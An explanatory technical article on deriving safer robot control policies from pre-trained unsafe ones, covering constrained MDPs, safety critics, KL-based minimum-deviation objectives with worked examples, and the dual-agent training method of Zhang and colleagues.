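# Deriving risk-averse robot policies from pre-trained unsafe ones

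## Unsafe policies, safety costs and the case for correcting instead of retraining

A robot policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps a robot's observations to its next action. Engineers train most policies to complete a task, but a policy can learn its task very well and still hit obstacles, drop what it holds or exceed a speed limit. Researchers working on safety correction try to make such a policy safer without training a new one from scratch.

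Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Safety Correction from Baseline*. A simulated robot arm has to push a green cube across a table to a marked spot, and a red cube stands in the way. A policy trained only to get the green cube to its spot pushes it along the shortest path and runs into the red one. The corrected policy makes almost the same push but bends the path slightly to go around the red cube. The first policy is the baseline policy, or original policy. The corrected one is the safe policy, though "safe" describes the aim and is not a guarantee.

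### The push as a constrained problem

At each step of the cube task, the policy receives 21 numbers, including the gripper's position and speed and the positions of both cubes and the target. It outputs three numbers that specify how far the gripper should move along each axis. An episode lasts 50 steps. The reward is −1 for every step the green cube is off its target and 0 once it is there, and it does not depend on the red cube. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Because starting positions vary, training maximises the expected return, an average over many episodes. If a straight push takes 12 steps and a detour takes 15, their returns are about −12 and −15, so training on this reward alone favours the straight push.

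To bring it in, the designer adds a second signal, the cost, which is zero on a safe step and positive on a step that violates a safety requirement, here a collision with the red cube. One could simply subtract the cost from the reward, but then one would have to decide in advance how many steps of delay a collision is worth. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model that goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, keeps the two signals apart. It describes a task in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, with a reward to maximise and a cost to keep below a limit. In the plain form that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the problem is

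$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d,$$

where π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, T is the length of the episode and d is the safety limit, the largest expected cost that the designer will accept.

Zhang and colleagues express the limit as a minimum share of safe steps, 95%, which is equivalent to d = 2.5 if each collision step has a cost of 1 and all 50 steps count equally. The limit applies to the average, so a policy that collides for ten steps in every fourth episode and never in the others satisfies it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, notes that expected-cost limits in general can permit individual violations, and that they limit the physical hazard only as far as the cost signal captures it.

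Training also needs some way of telling, well before a collision, which actions lead to one. For rewards, this is the job of a value function, which gives the return that a policy can expect from a given state onwards. An action-value function gives the same forecast for a state together with a particular action. Put cost in place of reward and the same definitions yield a forecast of future cost. A safety critic is a learned function of this type: from a state and a proposed action it predicts the future cost, or in some versions the future safety, of taking that action and then following the policy. The critic learns from single steps of experience. Its new estimate for an action is the cost of that step plus a slightly reduced copy of its own estimate for whatever the policy does next:

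$$Q_C(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_C\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. (With a neural network, training moves the estimate towards the right-hand side a little at a time.)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the arm is heading straight for the red cube, and only the impact counts as unsafe. The step that hits the cube gets the value 1. After further updates, the step before it gets 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and a step ten moves before the collision about 0.35. A sideways move that avoids the cube keeps the value 0. The critic can therefore rank the two actions by risk well before a collision.

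*Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains its critic on a signal that marks failures, so the critic estimates the discounted probability that the policy will fail later. Zhang and colleagues instead use a signal of 1 for every safe step, so a high value means the policy is likely to stay safe. They train two critics and use the lower estimate, because overestimating safety is the most harmful error. They also recommend a small discount factor, but this weakens early warnings. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 shrinks the warning ten steps before a collision from 0.35 to 0.001.

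### How a skilled policy comes to be unsafe

The cube task was deliberately built with an obstacle that the reward ignores, but the same gap appears in ordinary robot benchmarks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two dozen vision-language-action (VLA) models, large pre-trained policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. It left existing simulated tasks and their success tests unchanged and checked every run against up to eight safety rules. These include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 millimetres on shifting a bystander object and 15 degrees on tilting a carried object. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but each of them broke a rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful runs were unsafe. *SafeStage* (2026), which also scores what happens before and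 after the manipulation, reports figures of about 70%.

These rates depend on how one defines an unsafe run, and simulators do not model contact forces very accurately. Still, in a small trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

Their explanation is that, as the cube task suggests, nothing in current training or scoring penalises an unsafe path to the goal. In line with this, success in the kitchen rose from 43% to 82% across five policies, while the share of safe runs stayed at about half. A more successful policy can still be safer, however. In *RoboPRO*, a simulated household benchmark, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) found that the most successful of three VLA models also collided least when the scene was cluttered.

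Many policies, including most VLA models, learn from demonstrations without a reward. Training reduces the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, so if the demonstrator nudged a bottle aside or scraped along a shelf, the policy learns to do the same. Even a demonstration without an accident can teach a risky motion, since a straight reach that is safe across an empty table can cause a collision when something is in the way. Li and colleagues trained one model only on demonstrations that steer around obstacles, and it completed 38% of cluttered test episodes without a collision. When they added an equal number of demonstrations from uncluttered scenes, the figure was 34%. They suggest that the first model did better because its training data didn't mix obstacle avoidance with unconstrained motion. This is plausible, but with twelve tasks, a difference of that size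 could be due to chance.

A change of surroundings has a much larger effect. The same model, trained only on uncluttered scenes, completed 71% of uncluttered episodes but 24% of cluttered ones, and it completed only 16% of cluttered episodes without a collision. Training on both kinds of scene helped, but these models still collided in 9% to 15% of uncluttered episodes and in 32% to 45% of episodes with obstacles in the path of the usual motion. Six obstacles were enough to produce most of the increase.

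### Why not train a safe policy from nothing

Given a cost signal, one could discard the unsafe policy and train a new one on the constrained problem. This is possible in theory, but exploration makes it difficult in practice. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error on a reward, has to try a great many pushes before one lands the green cube on its spot. Until then every step earns −1, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from any other failure. Meanwhile, the safety limit penalises trials that go near the red cube, which stands where the useful pushes go. An arm that touches nothing stays within the limit, and training can settle on that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the earlier safe reinforcement learning algorithms completed the cube task even once when trained from scratch.

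The usual algorithms also need a lot of experience. Many estimate the safety cost from fresh episodes after each change to the policy, and they keep each change small to avoid exceeding the limit. In a simulator this only takes time, but on a real robot it also wears the hardware and requires resets and someone to supervise.

Better training methods exist for the unconstrained task than for the constrained one. The baseline policy in the cube example was trained with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed push as a successful push to wherever the cube ended up, so the policy also learns from failures. According to Zhang and colleagues, nobody had yet applied this technique to safe reinforcement learning. Much of the case for correction is that the existing policy has already learned the skill, with methods that would have been hard to use on the constrained problem.

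### The premise of correction, and where it fails

Correcting a policy can take less work than retraining it only if little needs correcting. Zhang and colleagues assume this, observing that in most robot tasks the safe policy resembles the baseline policy overall and departs from it in a few dangerous situations. They offer this as a motivation and do not measure it.

Some later results support them. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) includes a test on a real robot with a shield, a component that replaces an action when it looks unsafe. The shield intervened on 7.8% of steps. Over 18 episodes, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. With the shield off, it reached its goal just as often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. Changing a small share of actions was therefore enough to prevent the collisions. But 18 episodes is a small sample, and this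 policy came from a system that certifies much of its behaviour in advance, so a policy trained only for its task might need more correction. From 1,600 runs of a single VLA model, Fan and colleagues assembled 607 pairs of runs that began in the same position and both succeeded, one safely and one unsafely, which shows that the model could already do the task safely.

The premise fails when a task can only be done safely in a different way. If a low wall across the table replaced the red cube, the arm would have to grasp the green cube and lift it over, and no small adjustment turns a push into a grasp. Some of the results from Fan and colleagues may be examples of this. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. In three other tasks, even the safest policy broke a rule in more than half of its successful runs. Fan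 and colleagues caution that the violations may be unavoidable or the rules may be wrong for the tasks, and that these results alone are not enough to tell which.

The baseline policy may also have no skill worth keeping in the states where collisions happen. Li and colleagues found that their best model collided in 19% of episodes on single-skill tasks and 32% on tasks that chain two to four skills. Almost all of the extra collisions happened in episodes where the robot also failed the task. They attribute this to errors that accumulate until the robot is in situations unlike its training data. Staying close to the baseline policy does not help in such situations, because the baseline policy is what has gone wrong.

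### A safe policy, and learning safely

Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they aim only for a safe final policy and do not try to prevent harm during training. Their training procedure takes about half of its actions from the unsafe baseline policy, so the arm keeps hitting the red cube while the safe policy learns to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues warn more generally that a policy that is safe after training may still do harm while it gathers experience.

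Failures during training are hard to avoid because the safety critic learns what is dangerous from examples of danger. *Learning to be Safe* addresses this by splitting training into two stages. In a preliminary task, the robot tries a wide range of actions, including unsafe ones, and the critic learns from the failures. The robot then starts on the target task, with the critic restricting what it may try. The failures still happen, but the designer can choose a preliminary task in which they do little damage.

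Papers in this field, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, often use "risk-averse" loosely for a policy that violates its constraints less. Strictly, the term concerns rare and severe outcomes. One measure of these is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

An engineer can correct an unsafe policy in five ways. The first is to leave the baseline policy unchanged and train a second policy that copies it except where the critic predicts danger. The second is to train the baseline policy further under a safety limit, which changes its weights. The third applies to diffusion and flow policies, which turn random noise into an action over several steps, and it steers the action during those steps. The fourth is to add a safety filter that checks each finished action at run time and alters or replaces it if it looks unsafe. The fifth is to repair the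 network by changing its parameters until a verification procedure proves that the dangerous output is gone.

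## The objective: stay close to the original policy within a safety limit

The constrained problem for the cube task asks for the highest return within a cost limit. To correct an existing policy, a designer can keep the limit and replace the return with a different goal, which is to stay as close as possible to the baseline policy. The result is the minimum-deviation problem:

$$\min_{\pi}\ D(\pi,\pi_B)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

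Here J_C is the expected cost, d is its limit, π_B is the baseline policy, and D is a measure of the distance between two policies. Zhang and colleagues train their safe policy on the minimum-deviation problem. In *PACT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state the same problem for diffusion policies.

### Why the reward can drop out

The minimum-deviation problem has no reward function. Since the baseline policy already has the skill, a policy that acts much like it should earn much of the same reward. Leaving out the reward is useful because the people who correct a policy often don't have its reward function, and the policy may never have had one.

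Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, give a mathematical version of this argument for policies learned from demonstrations. They prove that

$$J_R(\pi)\ \ge\ J_R(\pi_B)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\max}}.$$

J_R is the expected return. D_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, where KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. ε is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the new policy's average, and γ is the discount factor. If the original policy earns a high return, reducing the distance between the policies raises the lower bound on the new policy's return.

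The bound guarantees little, though. With γ at 0.99 and a KL divergence of only 0.01, it permits a loss of 20 times ε. The theorem also doesn't cover the average divergence, which Burnwal and colleagues train on because limiting the divergence in every state is impractical. So the bound gives a reason to stay close to the original policy, but it doesn't predict how much reward a corrected robot will keep.

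Closeness to the baseline is only a substitute for reward, and the best policy within the limit may act so differently from the baseline that a search for the nearest safe policy would miss it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the nearest safe policy is not equivalent to finding the one with the highest reward. In their other experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit or leaving its lane. Their safe policy earned a return of 898, while three algorithms that maximised the reward directly eventually earned 915 to 944, or 2% to 5% more. Their policy may have earned less partly because it was more cautious, since it also had the lowest safety cost.

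Correcting a policy for safety can also increase its reward. In Wu and colleagues' manipulation tasks, a misaligned grasp often both broke a safety rule and spoiled the task, and the corrected policies succeeded more often than the originals.

### Two ways to measure distance

A deterministic policy gives one action in each state. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure distance as the squared difference between the two policies' actions, averaged over many states. If the baseline policy moves the gripper 3 cm forward and the safe policy adds 1 cm sideways, the squared difference is 1. Adding 2 cm makes it 4, so squaring favours several small corrections over one large one. This measure ignores how a deviation affects the task. A 1 cm deviation is harmless in free space but may be enough to lose the cube at the moment of contact.

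In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) show how much this can matter. In their simulated task, an arm takes a cube from a shelf, around obstacles that were absent from its training. When they moved each planned motion to the nearest safe one, the arm completed the task without a collision in 55% of 150 runs. Their own method, which looks for a safe motion that the policy would also be likely to produce, reached 81%. Collisions were rare with both methods, at 6% and 3% of runs. Most of the difference came from failures to reach the cube, because the nearest safe motion often took the arm away from both the obstacle and the cube.

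A stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action, so one can measure how unusual a new action would be for the original policy. The KL divergence does this:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_B)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_B(a)}$$

It is zero when the policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more weight on actions that the baseline policy rarely takes. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

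*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) shows that, for policies whose actions follow a bell curve of fixed width, a limit on the KL divergence implies a limit on the distance between their average actions. If both curves have the same width σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance divided by 2σ². It therefore penalises a deviation most where the original policy is most precise. For example, a shift of 1 cm counts as 0.5 nats if the original policy's actions vary by about 1 cm, and as 50 nats if they vary by about 1 mm.

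### The direction of the KL divergence

Suppose the cube policy chooses one of three behaviours at the start of each episode: the short path with probability 0.70, a detour with probability 0.25, or stopping with probability 0.05. A new policy that never takes the short path and keeps the other two behaviours in their old proportions has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from this baseline. Swapping the two policies in the formula makes the divergence infinite, because the baseline often takes the short path, which has zero probability under the new policy.

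The formula above, with the new policy first, is the reverse KL. It averages over the new policy's actions, so the penalty is small for dropping an old behaviour but infinite for adding one that the baseline policy never showed. The forward KL averages over the baseline policy's actions, so it heavily penalises dropping any old behaviour, including unsafe ones.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the new policy is too simple to represent everything the old one did. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes demonstrators who steer around a tree, half to the left and half to the right. The learner can only produce a single bell curve of fixed width. The forward KL makes it cover both routes, so it centres the curve between them and drives into the tree, while the reverse KL makes it settle on one side. *TD3 with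 Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) also finds that the reverse KL settles on one cluster of actions, or mode, and that this helps a control policy avoid actions outside its data.

The reverse KL usually suits safety correction better than the forward KL. Wu and colleagues choose it partly because the forward KL tends to let unsafe actions regain probability. However, *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) points out that training with the reverse KL can get stuck on an inferior mode. The reverse KL also requires the baseline policy's probability for each new action, and therefore the baseline network itself. Burnwal and colleagues have only recorded demonstrations, and they use the forward KL, which they can estimate from the recorded actions alone.

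Small deviations add up over an episode. Ke and colleagues show that the reverse KL between whole trajectories equals the number of steps times the average reverse KL per step, provided the average is over states the new policy visits. An average of 0.05 nats per step therefore adds up to 2.5 nats over the 50 steps of the cube task.

### Reweighting actions by their cost

With the reverse KL, the minimum-deviation problem has an exact solution that fits on one line. Take a single state and give each action a a cost c(a). A Lagrangian combines the goal and its conditions in one expression, with a multiplier for each condition:

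$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_B(a)}+\lambda\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)-d\Big)+\nu\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)-1\Big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, puts a price on cost: one unit of expected cost counts as much as λ nats of distance. The multiplier ν only ensures that the probabilities sum to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_B(a)}+1+\lambda\,c(a)+\nu=0$$

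The terms 1 and ν are the same for every action, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for π(a) gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_B(a)\,e^{-\lambda c(a)},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_B(a)\,e^{-\lambda c(a)}.$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(−λ × cost). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the same derivation for a reward to maximise, and treating cost as a negative reward gives the cost version. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the solution, π\*, is unique, because any other policy scores worse in proportion to its KL divergence from π\*.

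So far λ has been fixed. To meet a given limit d, we choose the smallest λ that brings the expected cost down to d. If the baseline policy already meets the limit, λ is zero and the policy stays the same. In practice, a training loop usually raises λ while the policy violates the limit and lowers λ once it complies. Wu and colleagues instead fix the multipliers in advance and use the formula as a target for retraining diffusion policies.

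### A worked example

We can set the cost of each of the cube policy's three behaviours to its probability of collision: 1 for the short path, which always ends in a collision; 0.1 for the detour, which clips the red cube one time in ten; and 0 for stopping. The expected cost of the baseline policy is then 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.725.

With λ = 3, the factors exp(−λ × cost) are 0.050, 0.741 and 1. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 0.035, 0.185 and 0.050, which sum to 0.270. Dividing by this sum gives new probabilities of about 0.13, 0.69 and 0.19. The expected cost falls to about 0.20, and the KL divergence from the old policy is about 0.72 nats.

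The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ. Its last column uses the returns from the cube task, which are −12 for the short path, −15 for the detour and −50 for an arm that stops and never delivers the cube.

| λ | Short path | Detour | Stop | Expected cost | KL (nats) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.725 | 0 | −14.7 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −16.8 |
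| 3 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.72 | −21.1 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.065 | 1.30 | −27.3 |
| 30 | below 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 2.18 | −43.0 |

A designer who knew the returns could choose a much better policy with the same expected cost of 0.20, such as one that takes the detour 89% of the time and the short path 11% of the time. That policy has a return of −14.7, as good as the baseline policy's. The minimum-deviation policy has a return of −21.1 because it stops in almost a fifth of episodes. The formula doesn't distinguish stopping from completing the task safely. Since stopping has zero cost and the baseline policy sometimes did it, the minimum-deviation policy stops nearly four times as often as the baseline.

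As λ grows, the robot becomes more likely to stop. The probability of the detour peaks at about 73% near λ = 5 and then declines, and beyond λ = 16 stopping is the most likely behaviour. This happens because λ multiplies the detour's small remaining cost. If the detour had no cost, it would stay five times as likely as stopping at any λ. So if the safety critic wrongly assigns a cost of 0.1 to a harmless detour, a large λ will push the robot towards stopping, just as it would if the risk were real.

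At λ = 1 the solution keeps both the short path and the detour above 40%, even though the reverse KL is known for picking a single mode. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for language and chemistry models. It finds that the number of modes that remain depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty and on how the rewards compare with the old probabilities, and less on the direction of the KL. A weak penalty, which here means a large λ, tends to leave one mode. In the tree example, the learner had to choose a side because it could not represent two modes. Diffusion policies can, so the reverse KL alone can't be relied on to remove an unsafe mode from them.

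The KL column also gives the smallest change needed for each level of safety. Reaching an expected cost of 0.20 takes about 0.7 nats, so no policy could do so within a distance limit of 0.5 nats. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) keep reward as the objective and limit both cost and distance. They loosen the distance limit during training to avoid this conflict.

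### Limits of the objective

The formula multiplies the baseline policy's probabilities, so if the baseline never lifts the cube, the reweighted policy never lifts it either, whatever the value of λ and however safe lifting would be. A tiny baseline probability leads to nearly the same result. Suppose the baseline lifts the cube once in a million episodes and still stops with probability 0.05, and that both behaviors have zero cost. The formula preserves the ratio between their probabilities, so stopping remains 50,000 times as likely as lifting, and a strict safety limit produces a robot that almost always stops.

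Safe actions are also hard to sample when they are rare. If a constraint rules out every unsafe action, the solution is the baseline policy restricted to its safe actions, with their relative probabilities unchanged. One can sample from this policy by drawing actions from the baseline until one is safe, but if only one draw in a million is safe, this takes about a million draws. On the shelf task, Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed up to 100 redraws, and the arm completed only 35% of runs without a collision.

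With a finite λ, however, the unsafe behaviour never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the original policy gives every action some probability, the KL-regularised solution does too. This property is desirable there because it preserves variety, but for a robot it means that at λ = 10 the arm still takes the short path about twice in 10,000 episodes. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the arm might hit.

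The example treated each behaviour as a single choice with a known cost. A real policy acts step by step, and until just before a collision every move has an immediate cost of zero. Each factor exp(−λ × 0) is then 1, so the formula leaves the policy unchanged until it may be too late to swerve. For a sequential task, the formula therefore needs to use the safety critic's forecast of future cost instead of c(a).

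Zhang and colleagues added a safety layer, which adjusts each action as it comes, to their pre-trained cube policy. With this layer, the policy succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 80% for their own method. They attribute the lower success rate to both the layer's short-sightedness and its crude linear estimate of risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Planning several actions at once doesn't fully solve short-sightedness, because a short sequence of actions can be safe from start to finish and still leave the robot with no safe way to continue, as Bhattacharya and colleagues note.

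Predicted cost depends on what the policy will do next. Moving towards the red cube is dangerous if the baseline policy chooses the next actions, but may be quite safe if the corrected policy will turn away. A critic trained only on the baseline policy's behaviour will therefore overestimate some risks, and its predictions need updating as the policy changes. Even with perfect cost predictions, reweighting one state at a time is only approximate, because an action also affects how far later actions will have to depart from the baseline policy.

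Finally, new actions lead to new states. After a detour, the green cube may sit at an angle from which the baseline policy never had to push it, yet the objective still favors similarity to that policy. Wu and colleagues describe how small deviations can compound during training until the robot reaches unfamiliar states and loses its skill. Because they train without a reward, no training signal corrects this. They saw the collapse when they imposed the full safety penalty at once and when they set λ too high, and they avoid it by tightening the constraint in stages.

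## Training a safe policy beside a frozen original: the dual-agent method

Zhang and colleagues presented their method at the robotics conference IROS in Kyoto in October 2022 and posted the paper online that December. In the abstract they describe the task as "deriving risk-averse counterparts from pre-trained unsafe policies". They call the method dual-agent because it uses two policies, the pre-trained baseline and a new network. The new network starts untrained, learns to copy the baseline, and departs from it where a safety critic predicts violations.

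The baseline policy can keep learning during this process or stay frozen. With a frozen baseline, the engineer must supply a robot or simulator to practise on, a test that marks each step as safe or unsafe, a required share of safe steps, and the baseline's action for any state encountered. The method uses neither the task's reward nor the baseline's weights, so the baseline can be a hand-written controller as well as a neural network. After training, the safe policy runs without the baseline or the critic.

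### The training loop

With a frozen baseline, Zhang and colleagues repeat the following steps in their Algorithm 1:

1. Toss a fair coin to decide whether the robot takes the baseline policy's action or the safe policy's action, and add a little random noise to it.
2. Set the safety indicator I to 1 if the step had no cost and to 0 if it had any.
3. Store the step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience that both policies share, and draw a random batch of old steps from it.
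4. Train two safety critics on the batch.
5. Change the safe policy so that its actions move closer to the baseline's, and also towards actions that the critics rate as safer.
6. Compare the average predicted safety with a threshold Γ, and raise or lower the Lagrange multiplier λ accordingly.

A coin flip picks which policy acts at each step, so the arm's path in training is usually a mix of both policies' actions. The chance that the safe policy chooses the next ten moves in a row is about one in a thousand. The safe policy can still learn from this mixture because the method is off-policy, meaning it can use experience that another policy produced. Each recorded step shows what happened after an action was taken in a given state, and that record is valid whichever policy chose the action.

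The baseline policy's moves are useful early in training because an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and would rarely reach the green cube. The baseline moves the arm to the green cube and then into the red one, so the buffer soon holds both the states in which the skill matters and the collisions that the critics have to learn from.

The safe policy's own actions also add states to the buffer that its copying errors lead to. If the network only copied recordings of the baseline, its training data would lack these states. Here the training loop can query the baseline for the action it would take in each one. That action may be poor in unfamiliar states, but it is often better than having no guidance there.

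### The safety critics

Each critic estimates how much safety lies ahead, as a discounted count of safe steps. Its training target for a recorded step is

$$y = I+\bar\gamma\,\min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s',\pi_S(s')\big),$$

where s′ is the next state, π_S is the safe policy and γ̄ is a discount factor for safety, separate from the one for reward. The two Q's are slowly changing copies of the critics, which keep the target from jumping after every update. Since the lower of their two estimates enters the target, both critics learn from the more pessimistic forecast.

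This pessimism counteracts an error that the policy step would otherwise amplify. Suppose three moves all have a true value of 7.8, and a critic puts them at 7.5, 7.8 and 8.1. A policy trained for safety shifts towards the third, and the critic's error of 0.3 then enters the targets for earlier states. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same mechanism for critics that predict cost. It finds that a standard off-policy algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier severely underestimates cost and often exceeds the cost limit, and it proposes adding a margin for uncertainty to every cost estimate. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, have several critics predict a range of costs and discard the lowest predictions. Both methods let the designer choose how cautious to be, which taking the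 minimum of two critics doesn't allow.

Zhang and colleagues advise a small γ̄, so that the critics' estimates cover only the near future. This makes the estimates easier to learn. If every target is off by the same small amount, the final estimate is off by that amount divided by 1 − γ̄, which is ten times as much when γ̄ is 0.9 and a hundred times as much when it is 0.99. A short horizon also keeps the corrections local. With a long horizon, the estimate for a move far from the red cube depends mostly on what the policy will do much later and little on the move itself. The drawback of a short horizon is a weaker early warning, which matters most for a robot that needs many steps to brake or turn.

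Anyone implementing the method should check the sign of the indicator I. The definition sets I to 1 for a safe step, but the description of the experiments sets it to 1 for an unsafe step. With the second convention, the limit in Algorithm 1 would require the robot to be unsafe most of the time. This is presumably a notation error, since the trained policies did become safer.

### The threshold Γ

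The designer chooses a tolerated share δ of unsafe steps, and Zhang and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if every time step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. To use this with a critic, they convert it into a minimum for the discounted count. At step k of an episode with T steps, T − k steps remain, so a policy that meets the definition has a count of at least

$$(1-\delta)\,\frac{1-\bar\gamma^{\,T-k}}{1-\bar\gamma}.$$

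Averaging this over all the steps of an episode gives the threshold:

$$\Gamma=(1-\delta)\,\frac{T(1-\bar\gamma)-\bar\gamma\,(1-\bar\gamma^{\,T})}{T(1-\bar\gamma)^2}$$

The cube task has T = 50 and δ = 0.05. With an illustrative γ̄ of 0.9, γ̄⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, the fraction is (5 − 0.9 × 0.995) / 0.5 ≈ 8.21, and Γ ≈ 0.95 × 8.21 ≈ 7.80. For very long episodes, the formula simplifies to (1 − δ)/(1 − γ̄), which gives 9.5.

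The choice between thresholds of 7.80 and 9.5 must match how the critic treats the end of an episode. If it counts only the steps within a 50-step episode, even a perfectly safe policy averages 8.21, because states near the end have few steps left. No policy can then reach 9.5, so λ will rise throughout training.

The opposite mismatch makes the limit too lax. In Algorithm 1 as printed, the critic's target always includes an estimate for the next state, even at the last step of an episode. A critic trained on this target scores policies as if episodes never ended, so a perfectly safe policy scores 10. A threshold of 7.80 then requires only 78% safe steps instead of 95%. The table shows how this gap depends on the discount factor. Its last column gives the share of safe steps that the 50-step threshold requires with such a critic.

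| γ̄ | Γ for 50 steps | Γ for endless episodes | Share of safe steps actually demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.9 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 7.80 | 9.5 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 20.7 | 95 | 21% |

The two thresholds nearly agree when the safety horizon is short, which is another reason to prefer a short horizon. The mismatch may have affected the published experiments, depending on the discount factor and how the code treated the last step of an episode.

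Even with a matching critic, the threshold is weaker than the definition it comes from, because the definition applies to every time step and Γ only limits an average. Suppose the arm hits the red cube at steps 21 and 22 of every episode and is safe otherwise. With γ̄ at 0.9, its average count is about 7.85, which meets the threshold of 7.80 even though the arm violates the definition at both steps.

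The average is also over the wrong states, because it uses states from the replay buffer, and the baseline policy chose about half of the moves that led to them. The buffer therefore probably contains more states close to the red cube than the safe policy will meet when it runs alone. This should make the limit stricter than intended, but that isn't guaranteed.

A tighter alternative is to set a limit for each state. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit from the same group for safe driving policies, includes an algorithm that does this by using a second neural network to output a different multiplier for every state. This second network makes training harder. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports severe oscillations when such a network learns by the ordinary multiplier rule, and adds a quadratic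 penalty on violations to reduce them.

### How the safe policy copies and corrects

The safe policy's loss combines the imitation error with the safety limit:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_s\big\|\pi_S(s)-\pi_B(s)\big\|^2+\lambda\Big(\Gamma-\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q_I(s,\pi_S(s))\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two policies' actions, averaged over a batch of states. The second is the shortfall in predicted safety, weighted by λ. Each pass through the loop adjusts the safe policy's weights slightly to reduce the total.

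It helps to look at a single state and assume that the network is free to choose any action there. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to the action is zero, which happens at

$$\pi_S(s)=\pi_B(s)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla_a Q_I(s,a).$$

The last factor is the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. It points in the direction that improves predicted safety fastest, and it is large when a small change in the action makes a large difference. While the gripper is far from the red cube, small changes to its movement hardly affect the risk, so the gradient is close to zero and the safe policy copies the baseline. Near the cube the gradient is large, and the safe policy adds a sideways movement. One loss, with one multiplier for all states, can therefore produce a policy that differs from the original in only a few states.

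The slope is also zero when a collision is unavoidable, because then no action helps. The safe policy then copies the baseline's action and collides, even if a slower approach would do less damage, since the indicator doesn't distinguish a hard impact from a light one. If the arm approaches the red cube head-on, the safest change may be straight backwards, and the correction may then cancel the push instead of redirecting it.

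If the baseline sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, minimising the squared distance pulls the safe policy towards the middle, as in the tree example. Imitation then conflicts with the critic.

### Why the multiplier starts at zero and moves slowly

After each policy step, λ changes by the shortfall times a step size:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda(\Gamma-\bar Q)\big)$$

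Here Q̄ is the average predicted safety over the batch. Zhang and colleagues start λ at zero, so at first the safe policy only imitates. It learns the basic skill this way while the critics, whose first estimates are meaningless, gather experience of collisions. If λ began high, the policy would follow the gradients of an untrained critic. In tests of PPO-Lag, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a multiplier in the same way, *CSPO* (2026) finds that a large initial multiplier often makes the policy too cautious, while a small one can prolong violations or make the cost oscillate. The dual-agent method also prolongs violations, since the arm keeps colliding until λ has grown.

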